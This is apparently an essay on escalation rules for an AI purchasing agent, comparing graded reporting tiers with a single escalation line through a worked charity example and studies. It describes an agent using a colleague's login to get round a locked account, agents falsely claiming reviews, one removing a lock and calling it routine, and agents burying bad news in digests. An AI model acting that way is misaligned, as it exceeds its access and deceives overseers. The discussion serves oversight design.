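In the first week of the month, the agent places thirty orders with an expired discount code and pays £8 too much on each. A nightly check finds the overcharges, but only the manager can get a new code. Later in the month the agent pays four invoices late, for unrelated reasons, and each costs the charity a £90 fee. It also proposes a mistaken order that would lose the charity £700, and makes a £20 purchase with a colleague's credentials. Day 1 is a Monday, and the digest goes out every Friday.

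| Day | Event | Rule | Total on the running list | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Thirty overcharges of £8 with one cause | 3 | £240 | One entry in Friday's digest |
| 9 | First late fee, £90 | 4 | £330 | Digest entry |
| 11 | Proposed order that would lose £700 | 2 | £330 | **Interruption:** request for approval |
| 16 | Second late fee, £90 | 4 | £420 | Digest entry |
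| 18 | £20 purchase with a colleague's credentials | 1 | £420 | **Interruption** |
| 23 | Third late fee, £90 | 4 | £510 | Digest entry |
| 25 | Fourth late fee, £90 | 4 and 5 | £600 | **Interruption:** total at the working limit |

The order on day 11 is for £1,400 of printer cartridges. The agent has a standing instruction to reorder when stock runs low, but the equipment register shows that the charity has replaced the printers. The supplier would refund only half the price, so the charity would lose £700 on the order. The manager refuses it, so the charity loses nothing and the £700 doesn't count toward the running total.

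On day 18 the agent's own account with a hardware shop is locked, so it buys £20 of light bulbs through the maintenance officer's account. The charity needed the bulbs and the price was fair, so the purchase adds nothing to the total either. The agent still interrupts the manager to report it, because an agent that has used one person's login may have used others, and because the maintenance officer is entitled to know.

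The shop would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the same weakness with an agent that a user has told to find a shirt but not buy it. If the user approved access to a shopping account weeks earlier, that permission may still work, and the retailer sees only a valid customer. A working login is therefore poor evidence that anyone authorised the purchase.

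The third interruption depends on small amounts adding up. No single overcharge reaches £50 and no late fee comes near £600, but the overcharges total £240 and the late fees £360, which together reach the £600 limit. If the log had not grouped the overcharges, none would have reached the running list, and the total would have stopped at £360. A refund of one £8 overcharge would also have prevented the interruption. Without the interruption, the manager would still have seen every entry in the digests.

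Waiting for the digest also costs money in this example. The seventh overcharge, on day 2, brings the group to £56 and puts it on the running list. The agent then makes another 23 overcharges, costing £184, before the manager reads about them on Friday. At the £20 per interruption assumed earlier, a message on day 2 would have been worth sending. For causes that are still producing losses, a manager could add a rule that compares the projected cost up to the next digest with the cost of an interruption.

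### Approval before the act

An agent's mistake can take effect as soon as it sends an order. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this moment the "action commit". Before it, a control system can block the action. Afterwards, somebody has to make up for it, for instance by returning the goods. Advance approval therefore has to catch some mistakes that, in an audit, could be corrected after they were found.

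A manager needs to know exactly what an approval covers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that run computer systems. A gateway holds the agent's command and shows a human reviewer its exact details, a preview of its effects, who requested it and why. The approval covers only that command and expires. Under such a system, permission to buy 100 cartridges would not let the agent buy 120, or buy another 100 next month.

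Expected loss is the probability that an action is a mistake multiplied by the loss if it is. The register makes it almost certain that the cartridge order is a mistake, so the expected loss is close to £700. If the probability had been only 80%, the expected loss would have been £560, and the order would have gone through without approval unless the second half of rule 2 applied.

That is hard to defend when asking costs £20. If the manager always spots a mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever

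*q* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the probability of a mistake, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of asking. For a £700 loss, that means any probability above about 3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its chance of success falls below 90%, and an agent that summarises content when it falls below 50%. By this formula, those figures suit losses of ten times and twice the cost of asking.

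Using the working limit as the approval limit is therefore lenient, but an approval limit of £20 could produce so many prompts that the manager stops reading them. A reasonable middle course is to require approval when the expected loss exceeds what remains of the working limit. On day 11 the running list stood at £330, leaving £270, so the order would have needed approval if the chance of a mistake was above 39%. The manager could also set a separate approval limit below the working limit.

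The second half of rule 2 applies only when a mistake would be both permanent and seriously harmful. It doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is, which an agent may badly underestimate. A £12 train ticket may be non-refundable, but losing £12 is not serious. Deleting the only copy of the charity's supplier contracts would meet both conditions, even if the agent was confident that nobody needed them.

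Waiting for approval can also do damage, such as a £90 late fee on an invoice held while the manager is away. Tallam's design includes alternatives to yes or no, such as rewriting the action, reducing the agent's permissions, or deferring the action until some condition holds. The charity's system could let the agent buy five cartridges while holding the rest of the order. If nobody answers by the deadline, the safe default for an irreversible action is not to take it and to ask someone else.

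### A working limit that triggers a report

Unlike performance materiality, the agent's working limit triggers a report. It stands in for the FRC's rule on a running total that approaches overall materiality. That rule leaves the exact point to the auditor, but software needs a number. An agent's work may also have no natural end when someone must check the total, as an auditor must before signing an opinion.

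The right ratio between the two limits depends on how much the checks miss. If they find a share *d* of all losses by value, a list totalling £600 implies actual losses of about £600/*d*. For the agent to interrupt the manager, on average, before actual losses pass the overall limit of £1,000, the working limit should be no more than *d* × £1,000. A working limit of £600 is therefore low enough only if the checks find at least 60% of losses by value.

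That may be optimistic. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of defects. If the charity's checks missed the same share of losses, a list totalling £600 would imply actual losses of about £1,400, and the working limit should be about £420. The manager could measure the share missed by planting a few known errors in test invoices and counting how many the checks miss.

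If the total stayed at £600 after the third interruption, every later entry would interrupt the manager again. The count towards the next interruption can therefore restart from zero once the manager has reviewed the entries and decided what to do. But a separate total for the year should keep running. Otherwise an agent that lost £590 every month, and started each month with a clean list, would lose £7,080 a year without triggering rule 5.

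### Cheap logs and scarce attention

Logging an £8 overcharge takes almost no storage, so the agent's reporting floor is there to limit how much the manager has to read. The agent logs each of the thirty overcharges separately and covers them all in one line of the digest.

Keeping everything also helps when limits change. The charity's manager can lower the floor from £50 to £20 and have the software sort the whole month again, which an auditor who had left small errors unrecorded could not do.

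Full logs may also become a legal requirement for some agents. According to Fortune, the AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users under documented, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the records of the retailer and the payment service. The charity's log would have a similar gap if it recorded the purchase of the light bulbs but not the instruction behind it.

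However, a log that copied tenants' names and addresses from every invoice would create a second store of personal data to protect. It is safer to record only the invoice number and let authorised staff look up the rest.

### Limits that one person can set and revise

When an agent has a single principal, the limits can follow that person's priorities. The manager might tolerate £1,000 of purchasing errors in a month but want to hear about any failed delivery to a hostel, and can tell the agent this in advance.

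If the principal sets no limit, the agent falls back on the model's own threshold, which is hard to predict. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident various models had to be before they acted instead of escalating. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of a small and a large Qwen3.5 model by 25. Telling the models how serious each kind of error was and giving them more time to reason brought their decisions close to optimal. The tests used simple two-way predictions, so the improvement may be smaller in real work. The results are still a good reason for the charity to state its limits in pounds and to test the agent again whenever its supplier changes the underlying model.

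*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 paper on agents that manage computer networks, likewise treats acceptable risk as a setting for each deployment. It adds that a system can report why it stopped, for example because evidence was missing, its budget ran out or the risk was too high. The charity's agent should similarly name the rule behind each interruption, because "running list at £600" and "colleague's login used" call for different responses.

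The limits can go into the agent's standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has guidance on approval rules, progress updates and final reports. Software outside the agent should hold a copy of the limits that the agent can't edit, because an agent that could raise its own reporting floor could hide its mistakes.

The manager will want to revise the limits as spending and experience change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends setting thresholds as fractions of a budget, since a fixed number suits only some tasks. If the charity's purchases doubled in December, that approach would double the limits, even though the charity could not bear twice the loss. The manager might therefore leave the overall limit alone and accept more interruptions. Cheng and colleagues propose reducing oversight as an agent proves reliable. But a short running list is weak evidence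 of reliability unless the manager also knows how many errors the checks miss.

### Harms without a common unit

A privacy breach can't be added to a late fee unless it is given a price, and any price would produce strange results. If the manager valued each leaked tenant record at £10, the agent could leak 59 without the total reaching the working limit. The alternative is to give each kind of harm its own scale.

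| Scale | Log only | Running list and digest | Interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under £50 for one cause | £50 or more for one cause | List total reaches £600 |
| Privacy | Agent opens a supplier's contact details without needing them | Agent sends a staff member's details to the wrong colleague | Tenant data leaves the charity, or three privacy entries in a month |
| Security | Agent mistypes its own password | Agent asks for more access than the job needs | Agent uses another person's login, or three security entries in a month |

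The counts of three replace a total in pounds and make a series of minor breaches visible. But they are crude, because a misdirected phone number counts the same as a misdirected medical note, so the manager may want to move the more serious cases straight to the last column.

The privacy and security scales need a running count as well as a test for each action, because small risks accumulate. The network-management paper caps the probability that an action breaks a rule. If that cap were 1%, an agent that took 100 independent actions at the limit would have a 63% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

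Some harms come only from a combination of actions. An agent may be allowed to read tenants' files and to email suppliers, but the charity would not want it to email suppliers what it had read in those files. Tallam's design handles this by recording what an agent has read during a session and restricting what it may send afterwards. A prototype of the decision software worked as intended in internal tests, but the full design has not been tested live with agents.

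Because the scales are separate, the agent could lose £590 and cause two privacy entries and two security entries in one month without triggering an interruption. The manager then has to judge the entries together, as auditors do with errors in the notes to the accounts. The digest can help by placing entries with a common cause side by side and by marking any month in which two scales are more than halfway to their limits.

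### Sub-agents that report to a lead agent

Suppose the purchasing agent becomes a lead agent with five sub-agents, which buy cleaning materials, furniture, food, tools and office supplies. The reporting rule for component auditors would set each sub-agent's floor at £50 or less. But each sub-agent could then leave £49 of losses from the same expired discount code unreported, and the lead agent would not learn of the £245 total.

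Sub-agents therefore don't need their own floors. They can write every deviation to one shared log, and software can group the entries by cause, then apply the £50 floor once to the whole team. Large teams already have the technical means to do this. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards. If each agent in a purchasing team of that size had its own £49 floor, the team could leave almost £49,000 unreported.

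Sub-agents need to share approval limits too. If each of five sub-agents proposed an order with an expected loss of £500, every order would fall within a £600 limit, although the combined expected loss would be £2,500. The database can prevent this by reserving part of the limit for each order as it arrives. The first order would leave at most £100, so the second would go to the manager.

If a lead can't see a live total, for example because a sub-agent works inside another company's system, it has to divide the limit in advance. Dividing £600 by √5, as in the group-audit calculation for independent errors, would give each of the five sub-agents about £268. If all five made the same mistake and each lost that much, the charity would lose about £1,340, more than its overall limit. For copies of one model, an equal share of £120 is safer.

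The Financial Reporting Council's standard on group audits is more useful for such copies. It lets auditors treat several companies as one component if they have similar businesses, the same managers and the same systems, and test similar transactions across components as a single population. Five copies of a model with the same instructions fit this description well. An error in one should prompt a search of all five, including those with clean logs.

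Using a different model for the lead would help less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in a set of 71 models, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points after allowing for other features. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old and the questions weren't about purchasing, but the pattern suggests a risk for any lead that checks a sub-agent by working out the answer itself. If both make the same mistake, their answers will match and the lead will approve the wrong one.

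Errors can also spread between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes teams in which agents keep reusing earlier messages until a single error becomes a false consensus. If one sub-agent reported that a supplier offered 60 days to pay when the true term was 30, the others might repeat it, and the lead might take five matching reports as confirmation when all five came from the same mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with a verification step were better at containing errors than agents working independently. For the charity, the most useful check would be to open the supplier's contract.

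A principal can also test how easily a team passes on errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors in their inputs and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of team. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The experiments used knowledge and reasoning questions, so a purchasing team would need its own tests, perhaps with a false payment term planted in one sub-agent's notes.

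The lead agent should give each sub-agent only some of its own permissions. In Tallam's design, a sub-agent can never have a permission that the lead lacks, and it normally has fewer. The sub-agent that buys food would have no access to the hardware shop's account, so it could not repeat the light bulb mistake there.

The agent should report matters on the fixed list directly to the manager, with a copy to the lead. A lead built on the same model as the agent might see a borrowed login as a sensible workaround, and might have suggested it.

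## Graded tiers compared with a single escalation line

Under the graded scheme, the agent interrupted the charity's finance manager three times in a month of purchases. Applying simpler rules to the same events shows how much this depends on having several tiers.

### The same month under simpler rules

Suppose the agent interrupts the manager only when a single event would lose more than £1,000, the charity's overall limit. No single loss exceeds that limit, so the agent never interrupts. The £700 order for unusable cartridges goes through, and together with £240 of overcharges and £360 of late fees, it costs the charity £1,300 without the manager hearing about any of it.

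With a £50 escalation line for each event, the agent interrupts the manager five times, once for the cartridge order and once for each of the four £90 late fees. The manager still doesn't hear about the £8 overcharges or the use of a colleague's login.

A single cumulative line at £600 works better for financial losses. The agent adds up every loss, however small, and includes the expected loss on any order it is about to place. On day 11 the cartridge order would take the total from £330 to £1,030, so the agent asks first and the manager refuses. Late fees then bring the total to £600 on day 25. But the borrowed login adds nothing to the total, so the manager never learns of it unless the charity also has a fixed list of matters to report.

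| Rule | Interruptions | Cartridge order | Manager learns of overcharges | Manager learns of borrowed login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 per event | 0 | Goes through | Never | Never |
| £50 per event | 5 | Stopped | Never | Never |
| £600 cumulative | 2 | Stopped | Day 11 | Never |
| £600 cumulative plus fixed list | 3 | Stopped | Day 11 | Day 18 |
| Graded scheme | 3 | Stopped | Day 5 | Day 18 |

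The cumulative line with a fixed list interrupts the manager on the same three days as the graded scheme. Much of the graded scheme's benefit therefore comes from adding up small losses and reporting certain kinds of event whatever their size, and neither needs a middle tier.

With the digest, the manager reads about the expired discount code on day 5 instead of day 11. If the agent kept overpaying by £8 on each of six orders a day, waiting until day 11 would cost the charity £144 on days 8 to 10 alone.

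The events are invented, and other rules would do better in other months. If the £700 order were the only event, a £600 line per event would work as well as any rule in the table.

### When a digest is worth its cost

A simple cost model shows which deviations belong in a digest. Suppose a deviation will lose the charity *L* pounds if nobody acts. Reading a digest entry takes the manager a minute and a half, which costs £2 at £80 an hour, and acting on it avoids 60% of the loss. An interruption costs £20 and avoids 95%. The total costs are:

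- silence: *L*
- digest: 2 + 0.4*L*
- interruption: 20 + 0.05*L*

The digest costs less than silence when *L* is above about £3.30, and less than an interruption when *L* is below about £51. Without a digest, the best single escalation line would be at about £21. The digest saves the most at that point, cutting the cost of a deviation from £21 to about £10.

| Potential loss | Silence | Digest | Interruption | Digest that avoids only 5% |
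|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | **£2.00** | £2.80 | £20.10 | £3.90 |
| £15 | £15.00 | **£8.00** | £20.75 | £16.25 |
| £30 | £30.00 | **£14.00** | £21.50 | £30.50 |
| £90 | £90.00 | £38.00 | **£24.50** | £87.50 |
| £700 | £700.00 | £282.00 | **£55.00** | £667.00 |

The last column covers losses that become almost irreversible before Friday, such as a payment to a fraudster. A digest that avoids only 5% of the loss is cheaper than silence only when the loss is above £40, and cheaper than an interruption only when the loss is below £20, so it is never the cheapest choice.

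More generally, suppose a digest entry costs *c* and avoids a share *a* of the loss, while an interruption costs *C* and avoids a larger share *A*. The digest is cheapest for some range of losses if

*a* / *c* > *A* / *C*

The digest has to avoid more of the loss per pound of the manager's time than an interruption does. With these figures, a £2 digest entry has to avoid more than 9.5% of the loss. The range runs from *c*/*a* to (*C* − *c*)/(*A* − *a*).

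By this model, the charity's £50 floor is too high. A problem that loses the charity £49 if it goes unreported would cost only about £22 if it had a digest entry. A charity that knows what its manager's time costs could set the floor at a few pounds instead of following the auditors' usual 5%.

Under the model, each £90 late fee also seems to justify an interruption, whereas the scheme puts it in the digest, but this depends on whether reporting the fee sooner helps. Once a supplier has charged the fee, the manager can probably ask for a refund just as well on Friday. If an interruption avoids 65% of the loss and a digest avoids 60%, the digest is cheaper for losses up to £360.

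The 95% figure for interruptions is probably too high if they are frequent. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and a manager who was told about every £21 loss might also stop reading carefully.

### Experiments with graded alarms

Psychologists have compared on/off alarms with graded ones since the 1980s. A graded or "likelihood" alarm adds at least one weaker warning, such as an amber light, for less certain detections. The grades show how likely a problem is, not how serious it is, and every alert is sent immediately. The experiments therefore provide evidence about labelling alerts, but little about delaying them.

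In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 60 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated how much of each chemical to order and decided which containers to repair, while an imperfect alarm checked the containers for faults. The two-state and graded alarm systems each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the two-state system, all 68 were red, and 43% were correct. The graded system divided them into 16 red alarms, 88% of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of them correct.

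When participants couldn't check a container for themselves, they acted on about 70% of the two-state alarms. With the graded system they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders. When they could check, both groups made equally few mistakes, but users of the graded system still completed more orders, probably because they spent less time checking red alarms.

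A rough calculation from these rates shows that the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, not from catching more faults. If people without the option to check couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, users of the two-state alarm would have repaired about 20 faulty containers and 27 sound ones, while users of the graded alarm would have repaired about 19 faulty and 13 sound.

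In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found the same pattern with 44 students. People made fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage alarm than with a three-stage one, and fewer with three stages than with two, but only because they made fewer needless repairs. Missed faults and performance on the ordering task did not differ significantly. On average, users of the four-stage alarm acted on 12 of 18 amber warnings but only 1 of 34 yellow ones, so they may have been treating four stages as two.

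If so, a two-state alarm with a better threshold might do just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a stricter two-state alarm, which sounded less often and was right 69% of the time. Its users told faulty containers from good ones better than users of any other system, including the four-stage one. They also missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they nearly always acted when it sounded.

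This is the best experimental evidence for a single line. However, participants lost the same two points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, and 30% of the containers were faulty. Failing to flag a payment to a fraudster harms the charity far more than asking a needless question, so the charity's line would have to be lower, and many of the false alarms would probably return.

More stages seem to help only up to a point. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which people made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but there was no significant difference between four and five.

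Other experiments, reported by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that graded alarms had no advantage over two-state alarms when checking an alert became more burdensome. This matters for the charity, where checking an alert may mean ringing a supplier.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe report two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Adding a "maybe" level to the alerts did not generally improve performance. In the first experiment, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with the added level. In the second, pilots responded more slowly to visual graded alerts when the tracking was difficult.

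The newest experiment suggests that the value of grading depends on how reliable the system is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, analysed results from 18 students who searched baggage images with an automated aid. Two-state and four-level alarms gave similar results when the aid was 70% or 80% accurate. At 90%, people did worse with four levels than with two, and worse than the aid would have done alone. The result is tentative because only six people were tested at each level of accuracy, but labels that express doubt may lead people to overrule a system that is usually right.

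Hospital software that warns about dangerous drug combinations provides real-world evidence on graded tiers. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals, only one of which sorted warnings by severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that gap.

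A top-tier label doesn't guarantee attention either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings that a teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the warnings were unnecessary. People would likewise start to ignore reports of events on the charity's fixed list if it included too many harmless ones.

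### An accounting agent with priced errors

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, studied a problem closer to the charity's. They generated a year of accounts for a set of invented Brazilian companies, planted errors in the accounts, and had conventional software and AI agents look for them. Each missed error costs the company an expected fine under Brazilian tax law, and each false alarm costs R$250 of professional time.

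The table gives average costs for 60 companies whose paper documents were badly scanned. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because one of the study's checks failed. They also tested only one inexpensive AI model on these companies.

| Approach | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
| Flag nothing | R$26,430 |
| Flag everything | R$31,180 |
| AI agent with basic accounting rules | R$7,498 |
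| Stronger accounting rules, no agent | R$4,514 |
| Stronger rules plus an AI agent | R$3,835 |
| Stronger rules, with an AI model only transcribing the scans | R$682 |

Selective flagging incurs a far smaller penalty than flagging everything or nothing, but the figure for flagging everything is less informative than it looks. That approach reports all 19 kinds of error without pointing to any record, so by construction it finds nothing and adds 19 false alarms to the penalty for flagging nothing. An agent that told its principal about every event would at least supply the details.

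Supplying every detail can be just as unhelpful. In a test on 30 companies, Theodoro and Theodoro tried a control that attached every candidate record to each finding. It appeared to catch 66 of 71 planted errors, but caught only one when they limited the number of records per finding. The first score was high because the scoring method penalized false findings but not the time it takes to read a long list. A digest entry covering "all purchases this week" would have the same flaw as the control.

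Whether adding an agent to the stronger rules saves money depends on the price of a false alarm. Across the 60 companies, the agent found nine more errors and raised 123 more false alarms. It lowered the average cost per company by R$679, a difference that could be due to chance, but raised the cost at 45 companies. The nine extra finds saved about R$7,900 each, or R$581 per extra false alarm, so the rules alone are cheaper if a false alarm costs more than R$581. At R$1,500, the study's alternative price, they are cheaper by R$1,883 per company.

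The study did not test reporting tiers, but its break-even price suggests a use for them. An accountant can probably dismiss doubtful findings faster in a batch than as separate interruptions, so some findings could be worth a digest entry but not an interruption. The agent might also raise fewer false alarms with different instructions, since its prompt said that rejected findings carried no penalty.

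### The case for one line

A single line is easy to state, test and enforce. "Ask before spending more than £200" fits in one sentence. A tester can try purchases of £199 and £201, and a bank can decline payments above the limit. The graded scheme has three limits, five rules and a fixed list, and a tester would have to check how they work together.

Much of that complexity would exist without the digest, because even the single line that did well in the charity's month needed a log of every loss, a running total and a list of exceptions. Software can enforce several money limits in the same way as one. The objection that the manager must remember what silence means is harder to answer. Silence under the £200 rule means that the agent has made no purchase above £200, but under the graded scheme the agent may have things to report that are waiting for Friday's digest.

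A single escalation line is enough for some jobs. If a task takes ten minutes, the principal can read the final report before any digest would be due. A digest also adds little if nearly every deviation is either trivial or urgent.

More tiers also create more chances to misclassify a deviation. Even specialists disagree about how to categorize severity. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus on how many severity levels drug warnings should have or what to call them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three drug databases, calls for a universal framework for classifying severity.

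But confusing neighbouring tiers usually costs less than confusing interruption with silence. In the cost model, a £90 deviation that should trigger an interruption costs £65.50 more if the agent stays silent, but only £13.50 more if the agent puts it in the digest. The graded scheme could therefore misplace nearly five times as many of these deviations as a single escalation line before its errors cost more.

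The manager may also leave digests unread. If they open only half of them, an entry costs £1 on average and avoids 30% of the loss. A digest entry is still better than not reporting when the loss is above £3.30, but interrupting the manager becomes the better choice at about £29 instead of £51. Software can interrupt the manager when two digests in a row go unopened, but it can't tell whether someone who opened a digest read it carefully.

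Perhaps the most serious objection to a middle tier is that an agent can use it to play down bad news. An agent with a digest can list a borrowed login among the late fees and still claim to have reported it. Auditors did something similar when they told audit committees that errors were immaterial instead of asking for corrections. Under the cost model, putting a £700 loss in the digest instead of interrupting the manager costs an extra £227.

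The scheme's separate software and its rule on doubtful cases limit this, and the charity can also check a few digest entries each month against the original records. These measures work less well when the tier depends on the agent's own description, as when GPT-5.6 Terra removed a deliberate lock and called it a routine repair. A single escalation line would not have helped, because an agent that described the step as routine would have had no reason to interrupt anyone. With a digest, the manager would at least have had an entry about the "repair" to question.
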